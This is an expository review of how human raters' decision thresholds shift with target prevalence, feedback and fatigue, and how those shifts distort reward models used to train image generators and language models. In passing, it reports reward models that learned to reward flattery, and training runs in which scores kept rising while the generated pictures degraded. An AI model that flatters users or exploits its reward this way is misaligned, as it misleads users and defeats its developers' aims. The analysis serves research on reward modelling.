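Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases these radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

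These rates imply a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. They also imply a lower d′ in the clinic (1.37 against 1.79), but with so few cases this gap could be chance too. The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that no patient depended on their answers, so prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues explain that a cleaner comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice if half their screening cases had cancer.

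### Rare targets

Laboratory experiments can change prevalence while holding everything else constant. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated baggage X-rays for guns and knives. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because the volunteers became more reluctant to report a weapon. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

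*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that people's thresholds and the time they took to answer "no" both changed with target prevalence, but d′ did not. Wolfe and Van Wert conclude that prevalence affects both how much evidence people demand before they call an item a target and how long they look before giving up. Only the evidence demanded is a threshold in signal detection theory. A rater who gives up early may miss a sixth finger without having judged it.

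*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a target prevalence of 40–60% and one of 1–30%. Thresholds were on average 1.80 standard deviations stricter at the lower prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while d′ did not change reliably. The shift was larger with larger gaps in prevalence, and professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The true average is probably below 1.80, because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, often a sign that weak results went unpublished. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

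Greater strictness about rare targets is in the direction that the best-threshold formula recommends when costs stay the same.

### Categories that widen

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite shift. Students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% did not change how they judged the dots.

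The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and when the drop was sudden. It also appeared when they asked students to give the same answer each time they saw the same dot, and when they added a promise of $10 to each of the five most consistent students. In the fitted model, the effect was about 30% smaller with the bonus but somewhat larger with the instruction alone. When blue dots became more common, students called a narrower range of dots blue.

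Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rare, students judged more of the ambiguous faces to be threats. As unethical research proposals became rare, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

They did not calculate d′ or c, because "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer. But they knew the exact colour of every dot, so they could see where on the colour scale each group's answers changed from "not blue" to "blue". Generated pictures have no such scale, so a threshold could move in the same way without anyone noticing.

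### What feedback changes

Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained why the two lines of research disagreed. People who get no feedback know only how often they say yes. When targets become rare, they notice that they are saying yes less often, may conclude that they have become too strict, and start saying yes to more borderline items. People who are told after each answer whether it was right learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, because most items are now non-targets, and they become stricter to avoid false alarms.

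To test this, Lyu and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed the results of 51. Each person did the dot task twice, judging 600 dots with feedback after each one and 600 without feedback. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People then called fewer dots blue if they were getting feedback and more dots blue if they weren't. d′ stayed about the same in both conditions, but c moved in opposite directions.

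A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who did the task with feedback first showed no widening when they later did it without feedback. They seem to have kept the strict threshold they had just learned.

The researchers preregistered both experiments. The feedback also taught people where the researchers had drawn the line between blue and purple. That would make different people's thresholds more alike, but it doesn't explain why the thresholds became stricter when blue dots became rare. People who received feedback also sometimes rejected even the bluest dots when blue dots were rare. Lyu and colleagues suggest that some of these errors came from answering too quickly, so the low-prevalence effect is not purely a change of threshold.

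Later studies support the effect of feedback more strongly than the widening without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) is the closest to ordinary image labelling. It used a phone app where people compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 803 participants classified skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles, in blocks of 80 images that were either 20% or 50% melanomas. With feedback, they were clearly stricter at 20%. Without it, c was 0.31 at 20% and 0.34 at 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result from *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, in which experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became stricter with feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it.

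The evidence from visual search is mixed. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that at low prevalence, people searching for a letter T among Ls missed more targets with feedback but raised more false alarms without it. Across the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after each answer made the shift towards strictness about 0.97 standard deviations larger. But if the average shift was 1.80, the experiments without feedback must still have averaged a shift of at least about 0.8 towards strictness, so feedback can't be the whole explanation. Search tasks also let people give up early, which would lower the share of yeses even if their threshold stayed the same.

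Wolfe also measured how long the effect lasts. People were stricter in the block after a low-prevalence block with feedback, and more lenient after a high-prevalence block with feedback. The effect was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and the delay between blocks, which could be days, made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block.

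A rater's threshold can depend as much on how many errors they think they make as on how many they actually make. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which participants became more lenient after researchers exaggerated the number of targets they had missed. In one experiment, on mammograms, this feedback reversed the usual low-prevalence effect. Payoffs can also move the threshold. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people missed rarer targets more often, and that rewards reduced this effect.

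### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Thresholds can also drift when prevalence and payoffs stay the same. Since the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines as their watches went on, psychologists have expected people to miss more targets the longer they search. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for this decline among 360 experts who read mammograms from about 1.07 million women in the English breast screening programme.

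Experts recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.69% by the 100th woman and 3.24% by the 200th, but the number of cancers they detected did not fall significantly. They also sped up, from about 74 seconds per woman to 55. The recall rate partly recovered after a break of 20 minutes or more, and was higher still, at about 5%, after at least eight hours away.

For about half of the women, two experts read the same list in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end of the list can't explain the decline.

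Experts who raise fewer false alarms without missing more cancers may have become better at discriminating or only stricter. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe this result as an improvement in accuracy, but acknowledge that they can't tell which change occurred. A stricter threshold could produce this result if the original threshold was very lenient. Most of the women just above it would be healthy and show only minimal signs, so raising it a little would remove many false alarms and lose few cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour the explanation that experts become stricter and search more quickly, partly because d′ did not appear to change. They also cite a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which cancer detections fell by 5% over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%.

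A change in threshold could by itself explain the English numbers. Suppose an expert catches 80% of cancers at the start of a session. In the standard model, a threshold strict enough to lower recalls from 4.66% to 3.24% would lower the share of cancers caught to about 74%, or 7% fewer cancers. Detection fell by an estimated 8% or so over 200 cases, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. The data are therefore compatible both with no loss of cancers and with the loss that a stricter threshold would cause.

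### Auditing the rater's state

Similar drift might affect the human preferences used to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (July 2026, revised September), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to look for it. They are concerned that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The proposal deals with pairwise comparisons of text, which have no yes/no threshold, but the question is still whether a rater's standards change during the work.

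Suppose raters give a fraction f of the labels under strain, and strain changes their probability of preferring response A to response B by δ. The average preference for A then moves by f × δ. If f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, a 50% preference for A becomes 53%, and a Bradley–Terry model learns a reward gap of about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't shrink this gap.

Training against the reward model can then magnify it. In the idealised case, training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

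All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a framework, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of raters. The prediction most directly about raters is that their preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires data that only the companies hold. The framework does specify what to look for in timestamped labelling records, such as preferences that drift during a session or over months when the topic, model version and guidelines have not changed.

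### From one labelling round to the next

If developers collect new labels each time they improve an image generator, bad pictures should become rarer with each round, as the blue dots did. Raters might then apply a different threshold in each round, even if the people and guidelines stay the same. This is an inference from experiments on dots, faces and medical images, none of which tested it in reward modelling.

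A shift in raters' thresholds can make the same improvement look much larger or smaller. Suppose raters with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold label a batch in which half the pictures are bad. They will mark 50% as bad. The developers then improve the generator so that only 10% of its pictures are bad. If the threshold stays the same, the raters will mark 28% as bad. If it moves by 0.3 because their idea of "bad" has widened, they will mark 38%. If it moves by 0.3 in the other direction, they will mark 20%.

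Feedback partly determines which way the threshold would move. Raters of generated pictures often can't learn whether a label was right, because many of the judgments have no right answer. Without that feedback, they are more likely to widen their idea of "bad" than to narrow it, although the skin-lesion results suggest that the shift could be close to zero. A team that corrects its raters against agreed answers could cause them to narrow it instead, and Wolfe's results suggest that this effect might carry over into later rounds.

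Either kind of drift could give the same borderline picture a "good" label in one round and a "bad" label in another.

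## How do threshold differences distort a reward model?

A reward model gives each picture one score, even when lenient raters call pictures like it good and strict raters call them bad. The harm depends mainly on how pictures are assigned to raters. If the assignment is random, differences in threshold leave the pictures in the right order. Otherwise, a worse picture can score higher than a better one, and collecting more labels won't fix it.

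The reason becomes clear once the earlier formula has a separate threshold for each rater. Rater j says yes to picture x with probability

P(yes) = Φ((s(x) − t_j) / σ)

where s(x) is the picture's latent quality, t_j is the rater's threshold, and σ is the spread of the rater's perceptual noise (earlier written τ, which from now on means the spread of thresholds). A reward model with enough data learns the average of these probabilities over the raters who labelled pictures like x. What follows from the formula is true of idealised raters, and experiments have checked only parts of it.

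### Raters assigned at random

Suppose the thresholds in a pool of raters follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and each picture goes to a rater drawn at random. The rater's impression is s + e, where e is the perceptual noise, and the rater says yes if s + e > t. Subtracting μ and e from both sides gives

s − μ > (t − μ) − e

The right-hand side is the difference between two independent normal quantities that both average zero. It is therefore normal too, with variance σ² + τ², and the pooled yes-rate is

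P(yes) = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + τ²))

A single rater with threshold μ and noisier perception would produce the same yes-rates as a team whose thresholds vary around μ, so we can't tell from pooled labels whether a team's raters have different thresholds or noisier perception.

The pictures stay in the right order as long as each rater has the same weight for every picture. Every rater is more likely to say yes to a better picture, so the average yes-rate rises with quality, even if the thresholds aren't normally distributed.

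Pooling raters with different thresholds changes the reward's zero point and scale. A picture gets 50% yeses when its quality equals the mean threshold, μ. Compared with a single rater, pooling multiplies differences in quality by σ/√(σ² + τ²), where σ is the variation in perception and τ is the variation in thresholds. This factor is 0.71 if thresholds vary as much as perception does (τ = σ) and 0.45 if they vary twice as much. With σ = τ = 1, a picture one unit above μ gets 76% yeses from the pool, compared with 84% from a single rater with threshold μ.

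Annotators' thresholds for judging images can differ a great deal. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. An annotator who gives mostly 1s and 5s has the scale's four thresholds close together.

A rater's threshold can also move from one session to the next. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and situational noise such as fatigue, and reports evidence of all three in a set of text labels. If shifts within a rater have variance ω² and are unrelated to the picture, their variance adds to the total, and the denominator becomes √(σ² + τ² + ω²). When σ, τ and ω are equal, the scale shrinks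 to 0.58.

The number of raters matters separately from the number of labels. Suppose a team hires ten raters from a population in which τ = σ = 1. The ten raters' average threshold will typically miss the population's average by about 1/√10, or 0.32. A picture that the whole population would approve half the time might then get 41% or 59% approval from these ten. If the same ten people labeled a million more pictures, the team could estimate their average threshold very precisely, but that average would be no closer to the population's.

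### When different raters see different pictures

Suppose picture A has a quality of 0.3 and picture B a quality of 0, so A is slightly better. A lenient rater has a threshold of −0.5, a strict rater has a threshold of 1, and both raters have σ = 1.

| Who labels | Yes-rate for A | Yes-rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater only | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Strict rater only | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Both raters equally | 0.52 | 0.43 |
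| Strict rater for A, lenient rater for B | 0.24 | 0.69 |

Both raters prefer A, and A also scores higher in the pooled labels when both raters label both pictures. But if the strict rater sees only pictures like A and the lenient rater sees only pictures like B, a reward model will learn that B is much better. Collecting more labels would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimates of 0.24 for A and 0.69 for B more precise.

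The order can reverse even when both raters label both pictures. If the strict rater provides 60% of the labels for A and 40% of those for B, the yes-rates are 0.46 and 0.48, so B wrongly ranks above A. The order flips at about 58% and 42%. For larger pools with equal spreads, it reverses when the average threshold of A's raters exceeds that of B's raters by more than A exceeds B in quality. Pictures that are close in quality are therefore the easiest to reverse, and most candidates for the same prompt are probably close.

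*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) studies a more general form of this problem, in which each reviewer scores only some of the items and converts true values into scores by an unknown rule. A low score may therefore reflect either a poor item or a harsh reviewer. The record of which reviewer scored which items is part of the evidence, and pooling the labels discards it.

A reward model can learn to rank two pictures in the wrong order only if it can detect a difference between them. If strict raters work in the morning but rate similar pictures to everyone else, the model can't use the time of day and will average over all the raters. But if fans of an art style are lenient and tend to choose batches in that style, the model can recognise the style and will learn their leniency as a property of the pictures.

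The distortion also depends on whether the mix of raters varies between prompts or between images made from the same prompt. If the same mix rates every image for a prompt, threshold differences don't change how those images rank against each other, although they may all score too high or too low compared with images for other prompts. The ranking within a prompt can change if different raters saw the output of different generators, for example because new raters joined when a new version came out.

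*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao et al., 2026) documents this kind of change in real data. A technology company had two versions of a model generate 3D objects from the same 532 prompts. Three labellers, chosen at random from a group of ten, judged whether each object had a certain defect, and a trained expert checked a random 10% of the objects. For the seven labellers whose accuracy the paper shows, agreement ranged from below 40% to above 80%. Some labellers erred towards reporting a defect, others erred against it, and a third group made many errors of both kinds.

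Objects were assigned to labellers at random within each round, so differences between labellers should not distort the ranking of objects in that round much. But the pool of labellers changed between rounds. Two who worked on the first version's output did not work on the second's, and the rest did different shares of the work. A comparison between the two versions therefore reflects differences between labellers as well as between models.

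For the newer version, the labellers' majority vote gave a defect rate of 11%. Ruan and colleagues report that this was off by 13 percentage points, which implies a rate of about 24% by the expert's standard. This matters because, as they note, differences of a few points can decide which model a company ships. They found a large error in the defect rate and conditions that could reverse the ranking of the two versions, but they did not report an actual reversal or train a reward model.

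The closest evidence about reward models comes from a mainly text-based system. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes using feedback from users to develop language models for a consumer product. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied considerably between activities, such as romantic role-play and generating images. Reward models could therefore predict reactions from the type of task rather than the quality of the response. This is what the formula predicts when the mix of raters depends on something the model can detect. However, some of the difference between tasks may be real, since the product may have been better at role-play.

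### Raters who also differ in skill

So far all raters have had the same perceptual noise. If their noise differs, random assignment still preserves the order of quality, because each rater's curve still rises with quality. The shape of the pooled curve does change, and how it changes depends on whether the noisier raters are lenient or strict.

Suppose half the raters are sharp (σ = 0.5) and half are noisy (σ = 2). One group has a threshold of −0.5 and the other a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the pooled yes-rates at five quality levels.

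| Quality | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy raters lenient, sharp raters strict | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Noisy raters strict, sharp raters lenient | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Both pools contain the same thresholds and the same levels of noise but pair them differently. An improvement in quality from 0 to 1 raises the yes-rate by 43 points in the first pool and 18 in the second, while an improvement from −1 to 0 raises it by 18 points in the first and 43 in the second. The yes-rate rises fastest near the threshold of the less noisy raters, because their answers change quickly there. A single correction for scale can't fix this, since different parts of the quality range are compressed by different amounts. In Chan and colleagues' study, less skilled radiologists said yes more often, which suggests that skill and threshold can be related in practice.

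Differences in skill can also reverse the order of two pictures, even when all raters have the same threshold, if different raters see different pictures. If every rater has a threshold of 0, a noisy rater (σ = 2) has a 69% chance of approving a picture of quality 1, while a sharp rater (σ = 0.5) has an 84% chance of approving a picture of quality 0.5. Making everyone's threshold the same would therefore not be enough to make non-random assignment safe.

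Random assignment is guaranteed to preserve the order of the pictures only if all raters perceive the same quality. Suppose half the raters are careful and notice extra fingers, and the other half don't. Picture A is attractive but has a six-fingered hand, so its quality is −1 to the careful raters and 0.5 to the others. Picture B is plain, with a quality of 0 to everyone. With σ = 1 and a threshold of −0.5 for all raters, A gets 57% yeses and B gets 69%, which is the right order if the finger matters. If the careful raters' threshold rises to 1.5, A gets 42% and B gets 38%, so the order reverses.

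The careful raters still prefer B, but they now reject 99% of pictures like A and 93% of pictures like B. Their labels hardly distinguish the two, so the careless raters' labels determine the order. More generally, a rater whose threshold is far from most of the pictures has little influence on the order, even if that rater is the most perceptive on the team.

### Majority votes and small numbers of labels

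Teams often collect three labels per picture and keep the majority. If the pooled chance of a yes is p and the three raters are independent, the majority says yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. This probability always rises with p, so voting preserves the order of the underlying yes-rates but changes the spacing between them. When the pooled yes-rate rises from 50% to 60%, the majority yes-rate rises from 50% to 65%, but when the pooled rate rises from 85% to 95%, the majority rate rises only from 94% to 99%.

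With a very large panel, the majority approves every picture above the typical rater's threshold and rejects every picture below it. Voting replaces many thresholds with a single one that is not necessarily correct. Voting also exaggerates the error when different raters see different pictures. Three raters like the strict one would approve A by majority 15% of the time, and three like the lenient one would approve B 77% of the time, so the false gap grows from 45 points to 63.

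In simulations by Ruan and colleagues, the majority vote became less accurate as individual labellers differed more from one another, even though the average labeller still caught 85% of the positives and wrongly flagged 45% of the negatives. Zhao, Shin and colleagues write in *CARE* (2026) that majority voting among AI judges assumes the judges make independent errors, and can amplify the errors they share.

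Rankings of whole systems can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that majority voting became less accurate and less stable as strict and lenient annotators were added. But in a separate test in which up to 40% of annotators were adversarial, every method of combining labels still ranked the simulated AI systems with over 98.8% accuracy. Rankings were less robust when the systems were close in quality.

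*Whose Gold?* (2026) found a similar contrast in real text judgments. Between different pools of annotators, the labels on 29.8% of items reversed, but the leaderboard of models stayed exactly the same. The stable leaderboard is reassuring for choosing the best model, because each model's score averages over many items, but less so for training a reward model, which has to learn from the individual items.

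Using the majority vote of several raters instead of a single rater's labels can change which of two classifiers looks better, though only in rare circumstances. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) constructs an example with raters who are right about 85% of positives and 93% of negatives. One classifier has the same error rates as the raters, and the other is better on positives but worse on negatives. One of the classifiers scores higher against single raters' labels, and the other scores higher against the majority vote of three raters. This reversal happens only when the second classifier's accuracy on positives is within a fraction of a percentage point of 96%.

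Chance also adds error when each picture has few labels. If three randomly drawn raters label A and another three label B, the worse picture gets more yeses 26% of the time, and the two tie 31% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues also point out that if a single vote decides an item's majority label, removing one annotator can flip it. A reward model can average such errors out over thousands of similar pictures, so one label per picture can be enough for training if raters are assigned at random. Someone who uses the votes directly to choose between two pictures can't average the errors out this way.

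### Users who choose whether to react

Paid raters label what they are given, whereas users of a product react only when they choose to. A simple model gives each user two thresholds. The user clicks thumbs-up if the response seems better than the upper threshold, clicks thumbs-down if it seems worse than the lower one, and otherwise does nothing. A better response gets more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down, so the share of reactions that are positive rises with quality. However, the size of that share means little, because two thumbs-up and one thumbs-down per hundred views give the same share as twenty thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down.

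Thumbs-up data can mislead a reward model when something other than quality affects whether people react. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, then reacted to the concrete answer at the end. Models that predicted thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so the data rewarded flattery.

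Differences in how often users react can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose 2% of users react to a clarifying question, and 90% of those like it. For the final answer, 10% react, and 70% of those like it. A model that predicts the chance that a response gets a thumbs-up will score the question 0.018 and the answer 0.07. A model that predicts the chance that a reaction is positive will score them 0.90 and 0.70. The second model avoids this error, but the few users who reacted to the question may not be typical.

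Behaviour such as copying a response has the same problem and gives no clear negatives. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that people copy factual answers that satisfy them but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even if they enjoyed it, so a response that nobody copied may be a bad answer or part of a good conversation.

Voluntary reactions contain useful information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) examined whether new users of Meta AI, a chat assistant, were still active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point higher share of thumbs-up in a user's first-day feedback went with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both click thumbs-up and stay.

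### Which uses of the reward suffer

Whether a distorted score causes harm depends on how developers use it. The table assumes that the reward model has learned the yes-rates perfectly and that all raters perceive the same quality.

| Use of the score | Raters assigned at random | Mix of raters varies between prompts | Mix varies between pictures for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best picture for one prompt | No harm | No harm | Can pick a worse picture |
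| Keep pictures above a fixed cut-off | Standard depends on the pool | Standard varies between prompts | Standard varies between pictures |
| Rank pictures across prompts | No harm | Can reverse the order | Can reverse the order |
| Add up scores for several qualities | Changes the weight of each quality | Weights vary between prompts | Can also reverse each part |
| Reinforcement learning | Changes the strength of training | Some prompts count for more | Can train towards worse pictures |

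Picking the best of several outputs is the most robust use of a reward model, because it needs only their order. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a model to imitate this kind of selection and shows that the training objective stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the rewards. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, similarly proves that corrections that stretch and shift a rater's scale can't change which of several responses scores highest. By the same logic, a shift and compression that affect all candidates equally can't change it either. *InfAlign* (2024) removes any distortion that preserves order by replacing each score with a calibrated score between 0 and 1, based on how the response ranks among the original model's outputs for that prompt.

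Real reward models also make errors, which can spoil even the best-of-several method. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if errors are normally distributed and their size depends on quality, picking the top-scoring output from an ever larger number of outputs leads to the quality level where the errors are largest. If that level is below average, the method does worse than choosing at random.

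Thresholds could contribute to this. The log-odds of a yes, estimated from n labels, have a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the yes-rate. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.20 at a yes-rate of 50% but 0.46 at 5%. A strict pool of raters very rarely says yes to bad pictures, so a logistic reward model could have its largest errors among the worst pictures. However, the theorem describes a limit, and the effect may be negligible with a handful of candidates per prompt.

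#### Cut-offs, sums and comparisons across prompts

The share of pictures that passes a fixed cut-off depends on the rater pool's average threshold. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and a team keeps every picture with a predicted yes-rate above 50%. The team keeps 69% of the pictures if the average threshold is −0.5, but only 16% if it is 1.

Adding scores for separate qualities can rank pictures wrongly even when each score ranks them correctly. Suppose picture C matches its prompt better than picture D by one unit but is less attractive by 1.5 units, so D is better overall by 0.5. Raters' thresholds vary little for matching (τ = σ/3) but widely for attractiveness (τ = 2σ), which shrinks the matching scale to 0.95 of its size and the attractiveness scale to 0.45. If the team converts yes-rates to z-values and adds them, C gains 0.95 for matching and loses 0.67 for attractiveness,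 so it scores 0.28 higher than D.

Developers of image models already deal with mismatched scales, though for other reasons. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, combine a reward model trained on about five million pairwise votes with checklist scores. Before adding the rewards, they subtract each one's batch average and divide by its standard deviation, so that no reward dominates because of its units. This normalization would also correct the sum for C and D, as long as pictures vary equally in both qualities.

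Choosing different weights is not an adequate substitute for normalising each reward separately, according to experiments in *Multi-GRPO* (2025). With rewards for legible text, correct colours and general appeal, separate normalisation gave the best results for text and colour. It also scored competitively on appeal with runs that gave appeal a much larger weight.

Rewards are hard to compare across prompts with either kind of feedback. Binary labels put all pictures on one scale, but differences between the raters of different prompts distort it. Pairwise comparisons within a prompt create no common scale because, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they determine rewards only up to a constant that can differ for every prompt. This problem can affect the reward-weighted fine-tuning that Lee and colleagues used, because it compares scores from different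 prompts.

#### Reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning experiments reviewed here varied the scale of rewards but not the thresholds of the raters whose judgments produced them, so the link between the two is derived from theory. Under the earlier formula, idealised training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two outputs by exp(gap/λ), where gap is the difference in their rewards and λ is the penalty strength. If λ is 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. If differences in threshold shrink that gap to 0.71, the factor falls to 4.1. Developers could undo this by lowering λ to 0.35, provided that every reward gap shrinks by the same proportion.

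It often won't be, because yes-rates flatten out near 0 and 1. Take two pictures with qualities of −0.5 and 0.5, and a pool with σ = τ = 1. If the average threshold is 0, their yes-rates are 0.36 and 0.64. If it is 2, they are 0.04 and 0.14. A squared-error reward model trained on the strict pool will therefore give the pair about a seventh of the variance in reward. (A logistic model won't have this problem, because log-odds stretch small probabilities. The gap is 1.13 for the first pool and 1.44 for the strict one.)

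Low reward variance slows training even if the reward model ranks the outputs perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to one seventh would thus raise this lower bound by about 90%. In their theory, and in experiments with language models, a perfectly accurate reward model could train a model more slowly than a less accurate reward model that separated the outputs better.

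In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, developers generate several pictures per prompt, then normalise the rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This cancels out any shift or uniform compression of the rewards. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that image reward models often give similar pictures nearly identical scores, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into strong training signals. Scores kept rising while pictures became oversaturated or unnaturally dark, depending on the reward model.

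Differences between raters' thresholds could make this worse. They bring the scores of good and bad pictures closer together, but there is no reason to expect the reward model's errors to shrink too, so after the division the errors would make up a larger part of the signal. Ban and colleagues subtract the average for each prompt but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This avoids the magnification but gives less weight to prompts whose scores are more compressed.

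The most direct test of correcting for raters' scales during reinforcement learning used text. Raj trained a language model with an existing reward model, once with the original scores and once with scores adjusted for differences in how raters use the scale. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, but the corrected reward did not. After one of its own experiments failed, *CharacterFlywheel* stopped using models of user reactions as a direct target for reinforcement learning and kept them as an extra score for ranking candidate responses.

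## What do ratings of generated images show about raters?

Two people labelled all the training pictures for Lee and colleagues' reward model, which scores how well a picture matches its prompt. The model's scores therefore reflect at most two thresholds, and the weight of each depends on how the labellers split the work. For example, if one person labelled most of the counting prompts, that person's strictness about counts became part of the reward.

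Lee and colleagues chose binary labels because their prompts were simple enough to make the criterion fairly clear. They expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts. They also added a training task that depends less on the labellers' thresholds, although those thresholds still determined which pictures it included. For each picture labelled "good", they made up false prompts, such as "blue dog" for a picture of a red dog, and trained the reward model to identify the original prompt.

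### One pathologist's standard

*Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (Sun, Butte and colleagues, 2023) applied the same procedure to medicine with a single rater. An expert pathologist checked 3,936 pictures from an image generator trained on photographs of bone marrow cells. The pictures covered 16 cell types, and the pathologist marked a picture implausible if it violated any of seven criteria, such as cell size or nucleus shape. The labels were binary to save the pathologist's time. The reward model learned to predict those labels, so its reward reflects one person's threshold.

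When a picture must meet all seven criteria to pass, small differences in raters' strictness produce large differences in how many pictures they pass. If the criteria are independent, a rater who rejects 13% of pictures on each criterion passes 38% overall, while a rater who rejects 20% on each passes 21%.

Approval rates within the study by Sun and colleagues differ by the same amount. The pathologist approved 1,484 of the 3,936 pictures (38%) in the labelling round. In a later evaluation, an expert pathologist approved only 21% of 400 pictures from the same generator before any fine-tuning. With samples this large, the drop is too big to be due to chance. Sun and colleagues don't explain it or say whether the same person did both rounds.

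Approval of myelocytes (immature white blood cells) fell from 51% to 8% in the second round, while approval of pronormoblasts (immature red blood cells) rose from 38% to 44%. These percentages are rough because each type had only 25 pictures in that round. Still, a uniformly stricter threshold would have lowered approval for every cell type, so the pattern looks more like someone changed how strictly they applied particular criteria, or like a different rater judged the pictures.

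Fine-tuning raised approval from 21% to 75% within the later evaluation, so the shift between rounds doesn't account for the gain. Sun and colleagues also evaluated the synthetic pictures without relying on a pathologist's opinion, by training classifiers on them and testing those classifiers on real cells. The classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, rose from 60 to 76 with pathologist feedback. A classifier trained on real pictures scored 79. The pathologist's threshold was therefore at least useful for this purpose.

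### How current data sets treat disagreement

Most later image reward models learn from comparisons. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) identifies Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPD as still the main data for aligning image generators with human preferences. In these three families of data sets, people choose between pictures from the same prompt. Comparisons raise different questions about thresholds than ratings do, but these data sets show how developers generally deal with raters who disagree.

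*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the largest datasets of image comparisons, with 1.17 million. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, with about 80% agreement. New annotators then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs to take part. An annotator who agrees with those answers 80% of the time would have a 63% chance of passing, and one who agrees 70% of the time would have a 24% chance. The test therefore selects annotators who share the artists' taste, as well as selecting for competence.

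Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues kept only pairs with high agreement for training, though they give the cut-off as 90% agreement in one place and 95% confidence in another. They also added pictures from the image service Midjourney, where users had picked a favourite from four. Those users judged pictures made from their own prompts, so their choices don't show how two people would judge the same pictures.

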